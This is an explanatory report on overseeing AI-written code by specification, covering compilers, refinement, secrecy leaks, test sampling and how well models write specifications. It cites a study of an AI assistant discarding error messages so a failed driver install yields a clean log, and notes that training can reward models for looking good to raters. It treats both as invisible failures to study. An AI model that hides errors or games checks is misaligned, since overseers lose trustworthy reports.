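# Overseeing software by its specification when AI writes code that people no longer read

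## From reading code to stating what it should do

For most of the history of computing, people wrote software, the instructions a computer carries out, in a programming language. In careful organisations, a second person read the code before it went into use, a practice known as code review. Since about 2025, many programmers have instead described what a program should do, had a large language model (an AI system trained on text, including a great deal of code) write it, and judged the result by running it. Much of the code that now goes into use has not been carefully read by a person. Oversight by specification is the attempt to keep control of such software by stating what it must do and using tests, proofs and other methods to check the program against that statement.

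In this report, intent is what the people responsible want the software to do and not do, whether or not they have written it down. A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, in anything from plain prose to formal logic. An implementation is the code that carries out a specification. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an implementation, such as a suite of tests or a second model acting as judge.

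### One program, layer by layer

A running system can be described at several levels, or layers, and a very small program is enough to show them. Raymond Chen's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (Microsoft, 2022) works through one. The intent is to find the average of two numbers. A specification has to be more precise, for example "Given two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 4,294,967,295, return half their sum, rounded down." The upper limit is the largest number that fits in 32 binary digits, or bits, a common size for numbers inside a computer.

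The source code is the level below the specification, and people write it in a language such as C. The obvious version is a single line that returns (a + b) / 2. It is wrong when the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits, even though it looks like a copy of the specification. If a and b are both 2,147,483,648, their sum is 4,294,967,296, which is one more than 32 bits can hold, so the addition wraps round to zero and the code returns zero. One correct version does the sum in 64 bits. Another halves both numbers before adding them, then adds 1 if both are odd.

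A compiler translates the source code into machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor executes. The 64-bit version can be done in four instructions on an x86-64 processor, the kind in many laptops and servers. Two copy the inputs into 64-bit registers (small stores inside the processor) and clear those registers' upper halves, one adds the inputs, and one halves the sum by shifting every bit one place to the right. The same job takes three instructions on a 64-bit ARM processor and five on a 32-bit ARM processor, because there the sum has to spread over two registers.

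The bottom layer is the processor, which has features that are hard to use from source code. When a 32-bit addition overflows, many processors save the lost bit as the carry bit. Some have an instruction that shifts the carry bit back into the result, which gives the correct average of the two numbers in three steps. The compilers that Chen tried offered no direct way to use that instruction from C.

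One commenter on the article objected that the obvious version is not really wrong, since programs seldom average such large numbers. The objection holds if the specification limits inputs to small values, so whether the line of code is correct depends on its specification. Chen replied that "the nasty bugs are in the corner cases". Another commenter recalled that Java's standard library had contained this calculation for more than a decade before people began to complain of wrong results. Both the faulty version and the correct ones pass a test that averages 4 and 6, so a test needs large inputs to distinguish them.

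### Why programmers stopped reading machine code

Before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine language or in assembly language, a notation that gives each machine instruction a short name. John Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, an early programming language for scientific work. Backus (1981) recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that earlier attempts at "automatic programming" had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and that most programmers had concluded that a machine could not write efficient programs. But programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer, so the economic case for automating programming was still strong.

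IBM began to distribute the Fortran compiler in April 1957. Programmers could read its output, but the output no longer resembled what they had written. It contained jumps that matched no statement in the source. The same loop statement might produce no instructions in one program and several scattered ones in another. The compiler team was "often astonished" at the rearrangements, although whoever wrote each part of the compiler could explain what that part had done.

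Trust in this output came slowly. After the release, the team spent months on errors that customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone, and sent punched cards with corrections to every installation. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, describes the long period that followed, when each manufacturer's compiler had its own quirks and programmers still turned to assembly language as a last resort to find out why a program did not work. Programming language standards arose from the need for a program to behave the same way on different machines. Loukides writes that today, when a C program goes wrong, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a compiler bug.

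Part of the reason is that a programming language has a defined meaning. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an essay on the comparison between models and compilers, points out that the Java Language Specification runs to 892 pages. If a Java program doesn't behave as the specification requires, the tools have a fault that somebody can fix. Such rules also determine whether the programmer or the compiler is at fault. Under C's rules, the addition in the averaging program wraps round to zero, so if the compiled program returns zero, the compiler has translated it correctly and the programmer made the mistake.

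A given compiler also normally produces the same machine code from the same source code and settings, so when one person finds a fault, others can reproduce it. And a popular compiler has millions of users, whose programs test it far more widely than its makers could.

Compilers still have bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reported 122 in GCC and LLVM, two of the most heavily used compiler systems, after testing them for 72 hours with automatically generated programs. Of these, 64 affected the release builds that people use. Such counts don't show how often an ordinary program would trigger a bug, a gap that *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) found in earlier research. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) emphasizes repair. Once somebody reports a compiler bug, maintainers can find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test that will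 fail if the bug returns. This ability to repair bugs explains why people trust compilers better than any belief that compilers are perfect.

### Generators before language models

From the 1980s, many companies used CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, whose output, like that of compilers, went unread. Developers described data, forms, business rules and reports, and the tool produced the application. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) traces this history, focusing on GeneXus, a platform for business software. GeneXus developers maintained a formal model of the business, made up of a data dictionary, rules, transactions and reports. The platform used this model to generate programs in Cobol, Java, C# or RPG, along with the necessary database changes. When a requirement changed, developers edited the model and generated the code again, without reading the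 programs.

People ran substantial systems on unread code for decades before language models. They could do so because the generator was deterministic and its input language was narrow. GeneXus developers could express only what the vendor had designed a translation for. Di Santi asks what happens to this arrangement when the input can be any sentence and the generator is a model whose output varies.

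### How far a model resembles a compiler

People who expect programmers to stop reading code often cite the compiler as a precedent. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from the software security firm Trail of Bits, reports that several engineers made this argument at a meeting of AI engineers in New York in late 2025. They said that some veteran programmers had resisted C forty years earlier because it gave them less control than assembly language, and that the same thing was happening again.

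The comparison is weakest at the input. A prompt, the request a person gives a model, has no counterpart to the 892 pages of the Java specification. "Add error handling to this function" might produce code that catches exceptions, validates its inputs, returns error codes or writes to a log, and no document specifies which is right. Trail of Bits tried to remove the ambiguity by giving three leading models a C function that adds 1 to a number and asking for a Python translation. All three returned the obvious line, n + 1. In C, the result of going past the largest value such a number can hold is undefined, and the program may do anything, whereas in Python the number grows. The article treats this as a silent change of meaning, which is a little harsh, since the two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result. But the example does show that even exact source code can leave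 out something its author relied on, such as a particular compiler wrapping the number round.

A second case in the same article is harder to dismiss. A developer ran Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help, and Claude rewrote a complicated function that looked like the cause. This stopped the crash, which met the request if that was all the developer wanted, but the tool's output was now empty. The actual cause was two files in the developer's own project whose names differed only in capitalization, on a computer that treats such names as identical.

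The most common objection is that the output varies between runs. *The Illusion of Safety*, a July 2026 study of AI-written C++ code, notes that one prompt can yield structurally different programs, and cites earlier work in which repeated requests to ChatGPT gave code that differed in correctness as well as style. The variation can also be trivial. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) repeated identical requests 50 times with the temperature, the models' randomness setting, at zero. In one set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six distinct texts, which differed only in details such as variable names, spacing and comments. But as Loukides points out, a temperature of zero steadies the output only while the prompt and the model stay the same. If someone rewords the specification or the supplier updates the model, the next program may be completely different.

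*Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that a compiler is useful because its source code has a defined meaning, and that repeatable output is only a convenience. Its example is a hypothetical compiler that picks at random which register will hold which value. The output would differ on every run, but the compiler would be as useful as before because every version would still do what the source code requires. A model with all randomness removed, by contrast, would still make mistakes and would repeat them. The averaging program supports the argument, since several quite different pieces of C all satisfy its one specification.

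Repeatability does matter in another way, because many people use the same compiler. When the maintainers of GCC fix a bug, everyone who compiles with the new version benefits. Code that a model has just written for one project has no other users, and nobody has found its faults yet. If the team regenerates it, what they learned from the old version may not apply to the new one. Engineers also cannot repair the model as they would a compiler because, as Eline observes, they cannot trace a bad program to particular weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, and correct those. Osmani (2026) concludes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that trust has to come from the checks around the generator, because nobody can certify the generator itself in the way they certified older ones.

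Defenders of the analogy accept much of this but reply that variation is harmless if every output passes a check. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* supports this reply by arguing that engineers have always built dependable systems from undependable parts. Di Santi tested the idea with two fixed specifications, one for pricing an order and one for deciding whether a user may perform an action. The model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs from each specification in a low-level notation close to machine code, each in a separate run and without access to earlier programs. All twenty programs passed every test case, 1,013 for each pricing program and 1,020 for each authorisation program.

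The result is encouraging, but ten passes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. A generator that failed that often would still produce ten good programs in a row about one time in twenty. The specifications were also unusually complete. The pricing specification set the rounding rule, the tax rates and the response to an unknown jurisdiction, and it required that subtotal minus discount plus tax equal the total exactly. Neither program had to store data between runs, which most business software must do.

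Di Santi's notation distinguishes meeting a specification from passing a check. A is the program and S is the specification, which contains requirements R, contracts C (conditions that must always hold) and interfaces I, along with tests and performance goals. A ⊨ (R, C, I) means that the program meets its requirements, contracts and interfaces, while V(A, S) = PASS means that it passed the validation procedure V. The experiment showed twenty times that a program passed validation, but never that one met its requirements, contracts and interfaces. Variation among programs that satisfy their specification is harmless, but programs that have only passed the same check may differ on any input the check did not try.

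### How much code people still read

By 2026 this had become a question about everyday work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, though Anthropic qualifies them with some care. It counts lines of code, and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 80% figure is, if anything, low, because the company cannot trace every line to its origin and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by a person.

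*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of significant lines in merged changes submitted by people rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both averages describe the same body of work, each developer was responsible for about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Changes have also grown outside the AI companies and their peers. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median proposed change had grown by 64%, based on data from DX, a firm that studies developers' productivity.

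"Code that nobody reads" can mean several things, and who could have noticed a fault depends on which is meant. Much of it is skimmed. Osmani, who helps to build a coding tool, describes a routine in which nearly every change gets an automated review and a person still approves what merges, but that person decides how closely to look, and not every line gets a careful read. The record of such a change shows that it was approved, but not how closely it was read. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for making this choice deliberately. Laycock wants experienced people to read changes that alter the architecture, cross a security boundary or could do wide damage, and sees no need for them to inspect all the others.

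Other code gets only automated review before it is merged. Meta's RADAR system checks a change using fixed rules, a statistical estimate of risk and a language model's review, and can then merge it without human review. People read some of these changes afterwards, but not all. Adams and colleagues count 331,720 changes merged through the system. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and prohibits human code review.

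Code is fully unread when neither a person nor a model looks at it and only its behaviour is tested. Compiler output has been treated this way for decades, and Meta treats one class of source code the same way. Some of its tools rewrite code by fixed rules, for example to replace an outdated function everywhere it occurs. Engineers vet the rule once, and the individual changes can then go through without even the language model's review. When a model does the rewriting, the output may vary from one change to the next, so Meta puts each change through the risk estimate and the model's review.

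## When a failure cannot be seen from the specification

When nobody reads a program's code, people know the program only through what they observe of its runs. (A run is one execution, from start to finish.) An invisible failure is behaviour that people would reject but that every check they rely on accepts. To make this exact, let a(r) be what the overseer, the person or team responsible for the program, observes of a run r. Let A be the set of observations that the checks accept, and let I be the set of runs that people would want. (Di Santi used some of the same letters for other things.) The invisible failures are then

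{ r : a(r) ∈ A and r ∉ I },

the runs that look acceptable and are not wanted.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. The user sees only the log, and the assistant can send error messages to /dev/null, which discards everything it receives. Suppose the user accepts any log without an error message. Four kinds of run are possible.

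| What happens | Log | Accepted? | Wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers install | No error | Yes | Yes | Success |
| The installation fails | Error | No | No | Visible failure |
| The installation fails and the assistant discards the error | No error | Yes | No | Invisible failure |
| The drivers install, but an unimportant step reports an error | Error | No | Yes | False alarm |

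Reading the log more strictly would not help, because the successful run and the run with the discarded error produce the same log. The user has to observe something else, for example by checking which driver the computer has loaded. That check makes the failure visible, so whether a failure is visible depends on what people observe. Most runs of most programs go unobserved. Such a run gives an empty observation and counts as accepted, because nobody acts on an empty observation.

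The set I comes from intent, which is wider than the written specification. One reason, given in Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, is that a requirement concerns the world around the machine, whereas a specification mentions only the parts of that world that the machine shares. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose definitions are widely used, also defines failure by what a system is for. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure. This makes the boundary of I unclear in places, but a clean log with no drivers is clearly not what someone who asked for working drivers wanted.

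Training can push a model towards failures that raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues analysed training on human ratings when the raters see only part of each run. With unlimited ratings, this training rewards runs for how good they look to the raters. The paper proves that if the resulting model falls short of the best one available, it makes the raters overestimate its results, gives up real performance to look better to them, or does both. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same observation.

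### What refinement preserves

One defence is to prove that a program does nothing its specification forbids. A program refines its specification if the specification permits every run the program can produce. Specifications usually leave choices open, and a programmer who settles one removes some permitted runs and adds none.

Refinement preserves any property that people can judge one run at a time, such as the rule that a program must never write to the network after reading a file. Let Q be the set of runs that obey this rule. If every run the specification permits obeys the rule (S ⊆ Q), and the program refines the specification (P ⊆ S), then every run of the program obeys it too (P ⊆ Q).

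Secrecy is different. Suppose a specification requires a function to return one bit, either 0 or 1, and the program containing it holds a secret key. If we write each run as (key bit, output), for one bit of the key, the specification permits all four pairs: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). An outsider who knows only the specification and sees the output 1 learns nothing about the key bit, because it could still be 0 or 1.

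Now suppose the function returns the key bit. Its only runs are (0,0) and (1,1). The specification permits both, so the function refines it. But an outsider who knows how the function works and sees a 1 knows that the key bit is 1. If each call returns the next bit, 128 calls reveal a 128-bit key.

The function is at fault because it cannot produce the runs (0,1) and (1,0). No single run is at fault, since a function that tossed a coin would also match the key bit half the time. The definition of an invisible failure therefore needs a second form for whole programs, in which every run gives an accepted observation but people would not want the set of runs P.

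Clarkson and Schneider use almost the same example in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty, and define it as the collection of all sets that satisfy the requirement. A requirement on average response time is another example. If a system can respond in 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, the average over its runs is 1 second. A refinement that keeps only the slower run adds no new behavior, but raises the average to 1.5 seconds.

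*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) names a 1989 paper as one of the first to show that a correct refinement may fail to preserve secrecy. McLean pointed out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) that removing permitted outputs is enough to open a channel where there was none, so such leaks need not come from low-level details that the specification omits, such as timing.

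This happens in realistic code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a published design for a stack that several parts of a program can use at the same time. A stack is a store that returns the newest item first. The design refines a simpler stack in which every operation is an indivisible step. A program that keeps a secret when it uses the simpler stack can, when it uses the refined one, leak that secret to someone who controls the order in which the program's parts run.

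Encryption is a more serious case. Many encryption methods use random values, so one message has many valid encrypted forms, and a dishonest program can leak information through the form it chooses. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) showed that an attacker who replaces the encryption program can do this to a large class of common methods. The attacker can then recover the message from the output, which users cannot distinguish from honest output. The paper concludes that giving the program this choice is dangerous. The attack worked on randomized methods that keep no record between messages, but not on deterministic methods that do.

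One remedy is to remove the choice by requiring that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. This requirement still holds after refinement, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that violates it. It allows a function that always returns 0 and rules out the function that returns key bits. But it also rules out the coin toss, so it does not suit programs that need randomness.

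Other researchers have strengthened the definition of refinement. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* requires an implementation to reveal no more than its specification does, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a refinement that preserves a set of security conditions in systems whose parts run at the same time. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) explains that ordinary proofs of compiler correctness establish only ordinary refinement, and that preserving every hyperproperty requires the compiled program to have exactly the same behaviours as its source.

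A tester can also expose a leak by running the bit function twice, with different keys and the same public inputs, and checking whether the outputs differ. Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if some fixed number k of runs is always enough to demonstrate a violation of a hyperproperty, then checking the hyperproperty reduces to checking an ordinary property of k copies of the system running side by side. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extended the approach to a larger class of hyperproperties, using existing verification tools. All these methods work only if someone thought to require secrecy, and the specification of the bit function never mentions the key.

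### What sampling can show

Most teams test their programs but don't prove anything about them formally. Suppose that each test input is drawn independently at random from the inputs the program will receive in use, and that the program fails on any one draw with probability p. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli start from this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

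If all n tests pass, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, this upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The limit is about 0.3% after a thousand passes and about 0.0003% after a million. For ten passes the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact figure of 26% for Di Santi's ten programs.

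Rare faults easily escape such tests. A fault that occurs on one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, has only a 0.02% chance of appearing in a million random tests. A tester would need about 13 billion tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the function takes a single 32-bit input, testing every value is quicker and certain to find the fault. At a million tests per second, that takes 72 minutes. The averaging function takes two such inputs, and testing every pair at the same speed would take about 585,000 years.

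The chance of finding a fault also depends on where the inputs come from. The faulty averaging code goes wrong on almost exactly half of all possible pairs, so ten pairs drawn uniformly at random from the full range would have a 99.9% chance of exposing it. But a sample taken from ordinary use, with mostly small numbers, might miss the fault for years. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), warn that it is usually impossible to infer from failure-free operation in one context that a system will perform acceptably in another, similar one. An attacker who knows the one input in 2³² that triggers a fault can supply it on the first attempt.

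For systems on which lives depend, the required test times are impractically long. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies under test at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years.

All of this assumes that the check detects a failure when one occurs. Passing n tests limits how often the program produces an observation outside A, but does not limit how often it produces a run outside I. For example, if a check tests only whether the output is a bit, the function that leaks the key will pass every time.

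### Five classes of invisible failure

Unwanted runs that escape notice fall into five classes. The specification may permit the run, the check may be too weak, or the evidence may lie outside what the overseer observes. The program that runs may also differ from the source code, either because a tool changed it during translation or because someone replaced it afterwards.

| Class | How the failure arises | Would a reader of the source code see it? |
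|---|---|---|
| Intent left undecided | The specification permits behaviour that people do not want, often because a request was ambiguous. | Only if the reader knows the intent |
| Checks satisfied without the job being done | The program produces what the checks look for but does not do the work. | Usually |
| Effects outside what is observed | The program does something that the overseer's observations do not capture, such as leaking a secret through its timing. | Sometimes |
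| Translators that add behaviour | A compiler or other tool gives the running program behaviour that is absent from the source. | No |
| Substitution after review | Someone replaces the approved program before it reaches its users. | No, because the reader saw a different program |

The classes can overlap. The assistant that discards its error message satisfies the check without doing the job, by keeping the evidence out of the log. But the classes need different remedies. More tests, or stricter ones, can expose a program that merely satisfies its existing tests, but to detect an effect that leaves the observations unchanged, the overseer has to observe something new.

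Reading code reveals little about intentions that nobody wrote down. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to review the code without a specification. Claude found five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. The models did much worse when the code broke only a rule from a specialised field. One function accepted codes for external causes of injury as a patient's principal diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. Four AI models reviewed it five times each, and none caught the error. Another function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake every time.

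Tests that stated the rules caught every planted bug, but the comparison was biased in their favor because their author knew where the bugs were. The reviewers were AI models. A person who assigns diagnosis codes for a living might well have noticed the first error, but would have relied on knowledge from outside the code.

Reading the code helps most when software passes its checks without doing its job. According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, such code tends to fail quietly. It may catch an error and carry on, or return a plausible value when it should have stopped. Anyone who reads the source can see a line that ignores an error. However, *AIRA* adds that ordinary code review is poorly adapted to this pattern because human programmers produce it less often.

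Reading source code may reveal only some of the effects that a program's checks do not observe. A call that sends data to an unknown address stands out in the source, but a timing leak may depend on how the compiler and processor handle ordinary code. Reading the source also does not protect against translators that add behaviour, such as the compiler with a hidden back door in Ken Thompson's well-known example, or against code substituted after review. A team that stops reading code therefore loses little protection against altered translators and substituted code, but a good deal against programs that only satisfy their checks.

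Other classifications serve other purposes. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) sorts problems by the kind of defect. It counts 87 syntax and type errors, many of which a compiler would reject at once, and 50 cases of code that did not implement everything required, which can go unnoticed if no test covers the missing part. Zietsman sorts defects by why an executable specification misses them, for example because nobody wrote the relevant scenario, because covering every combination would be impractical, or because the specification itself is wrong. That scheme has no category for a faulty translator or a substituted program. Avižienis and colleagues include faulty development tools and deliberately planted code among the sources of faults.

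### Failures that surface later and failures that never need to

Some failures that can't be seen at first become visible later. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it, and the fault in Java's averaging code was dormant for years. Other faults do damage immediately, but the damage takes time to show. A backup program that reports success without saving anything fails on its first night, and its owner finds out when they need a file back. In both cases, a later observation distinguishes the bad run from a good one, though the original check did not.

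A leaked key may never produce such an observation. The program keeps working, the owner still has the key, and only the person who copied it knows about the leak. The owner may not notice even if that person later uses the key to read messages. If the theft is discovered, little about it points back to a function that returned a bit the specification permitted.

Any of the five classes can produce both failures that people notice and failures that they don't. Customer complaints often reveal an undecided point in a specification, but a program that unfairly ranks some job applicants lower may never draw a complaint, because no applicant sees the whole ranking. An altered program may crash on its first day or pass on data unnoticed for years.

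Monitoring and incident reports can reveal failures that surface later, so that people can fix the cause, as users' bug reports did for compilers. They cannot detect failures that never surface, so a year without incidents is not evidence that no key has leaked. The overseer has to look for such leaks deliberately, for example by comparing runs with different keys, or rule them out before the program goes into use.

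## What the specification leaves undecided

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], the function could reasonably either keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to illustrate the intent gap, the difference between what a user means and what a program does.

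Models typically take the first reading, which needs only one short line of Python that runs without errors and looks sensible. Someone who wanted the second reading would have to notice that the 2 should have been removed, which is easy in a list of five numbers but hard in a list of ten thousand. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, reports that GPT-4 took the first reading of a benchmark problem where the second was intended.

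Almost every request leaves something open. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, notes that people who write tasks routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer. This does no harm when writer and reader share a background. Even if a model recognises an unstated requirement, it may skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers.

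Wrong guesses do more harm when the model can act on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) built 69 families of system-administration tasks from real incidents. Within each family, the environment and the safe action stayed the same while the clarity of the instruction varied. Across five set-ups of widely used coding agents (models that can run commands themselves), agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the instruction was ambiguous about which one to act on. Cues about how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect.

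### From examples to full specifications

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of a function's result. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri gives two:

- every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input
- every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

The output [1,2,3,4] violates the first postcondition because 2 occurs twice in the input, so the postconditions settle which reading is right. But they also accept [4,3,1], since neither constrains order, and [1,1,3,4], since the first counts how often a number occurs in the input, not in the result.

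Lahiri arranges specifications on a range from single examples to complete descriptions.

| Kind of specification | Example | Method of checking | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | Run the program | The ones in the tests |
| Code contract | The two postconditions, as lines in the program | Evaluate them whenever the program runs | The ones that occur in use |
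| Logical contract | The same postconditions in a language such as Dafny | A verifier tries to prove them | All possible inputs |
| Domain-specific language | A full description of a message format | A tool generates the code from the description | All possible inputs, if the tool is correct |

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that the code satisfies the postconditions written beside it. The approach in the last row suits narrow fields. For example, 3DGen, a system Lahiri describes, used models to turn the prose standards for 20 network message formats into a specialised notation. A verified tool then used that notation to generate the code that reads the messages.

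### Measuring a specification

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. If S is the set of runs that the specification permits and I is the set that people want, soundness means I ⊆ S and completeness means S ⊆ I. The specification "any result will do" is sound but useless, because it rejects nothing. People notice when a specification is unsound, because correct programs fail the check. An incomplete specification lets wrong programs through, and a proof that a program meets it will not reveal the problem.

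Nobody has a full list of what people want, so Lahiri's 2024 method uses a set of tests instead. Each test pairs an input with its expected output. To measure soundness, a tool checks that the specification accepts every pair. To measure completeness, it changes each expected output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an item from a list or inserting a random one, and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects:

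completeness = altered pairs rejected ÷ all altered pairs

The method needs no program, so a team can test a specification before anyone writes code for it.

One of the specifications Lahiri tested was written in Dafny by GPT-4, for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The first of its two postconditions required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second ruled out repeats. The researchers who compiled the collection it came from had reviewed it by hand and labelled it strong, their highest grade.

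For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected result is [4,5]. The specification correctly rejects [6], which is not in the second list. But it accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5], because it doesn't require the result to contain all the common elements. It scored 0.6 for completeness. An empty list also satisfies it, so Dafny would accept a function that always returns an empty list. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first postcondition (==> to <==> in Dafny) fixes this.

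Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the collection's 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the hand labels. It found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a function that always returned a trillion would usually pass. The tool also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one where someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

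A specification's score depends on which wrong answers the tool tries. The postconditions for "remove duplicates" would probably score close to 1, because dropping a number or inserting a random one nearly always violates them. Neither change reorders the numbers, so the score would not show that the order is undecided. Lahiri acknowledges that the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that people and models make, and that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

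### Asking the user

TiCoder, a research system built by Lahiri and others, puts the question to the user in small pieces. It has a model write many candidate programs and many tests, and runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If G⁺ and G⁻ are the numbers of candidates that pass and fail a test, the test's score is

min(G⁺, G⁻) ÷ max(G⁺, G⁻).

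For a function that finds the common elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the user the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the proposed result [2,2]. If the user answers "no" because the result should not contain repeats, TiCoder discards the candidates that return [2,2].

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this on 15 people. Lahiri's 2026 article calls them professional developers, but the study's table lists nine as academics. Each person did three short tasks, with a different assistant each time. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions, four of which had bugs, or say that none was correct. The first assistant showed all five suggestions. The second showed two tests beforehand, asked whether each should pass, and removed suggestions that conflicted with the answers. The third asked for the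 expected output instead of whether the test should pass.

Participants answered correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with both assistants that used tests, and took no longer.

The third assistant did less well partly because people make mistakes about their own examples. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half said 3. After an error like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have agreed with 3 if the second assistant had proposed it.

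In simulations where the user never made mistakes, one pass-or-fail answer raised GPT-4's success on a set of simple Python problems from 67% to 82%. Four more answers added only two percentage points. TiCoder gives a score of zero to any test on which all candidate programs agree, so if every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicate, TiCoder is unlikely to check whether the user wanted that.

### How well models write specifications

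If a model can turn a plain request into a formal specification, people might not have to learn the notation. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested this with Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 programming-contest problems. For each one, a model had to write a specification for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The specification had two parts, a precondition saying which inputs are valid and a postcondition saying which outputs are correct. (Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri. The meanings here are Lahiri's.)

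One example is a function that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In [10,20,20,20,30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the list to have a 20 at the returned position also accepts positions 2 and 3.

The benchmark needs wrong answers as well as right ones to catch such errors. Many of the wrong answers come from the contest site's "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. Problems have more than 200 test cases on average. The models could use the verifier and three sample cases while they worked, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

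| Model | Accepted everything valid and correct | Also rejected everything invalid or incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the two columns is the share of specifications that handled every good case correctly but also allowed something bad. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that is about 109 of the 581 problems. Many failures of the last three models, whose weights are public, were syntax errors, which the verifier reports at once. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

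A model asked to review the specifications caught many of the errors but not all. GPT-5.3 Codex, judging its own work, approved 49 of the 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### Twenty programs and a thousand random cases

Most of the test cases that Di Santi's twenty pricing and authorisation programs passed were random. Each program faced 1,000 of them, plus 13 chosen cases for pricing or 20 for authorisation. (The authorisation specification required at least 14 hand-picked cases of valid requests, but the results list 12.)

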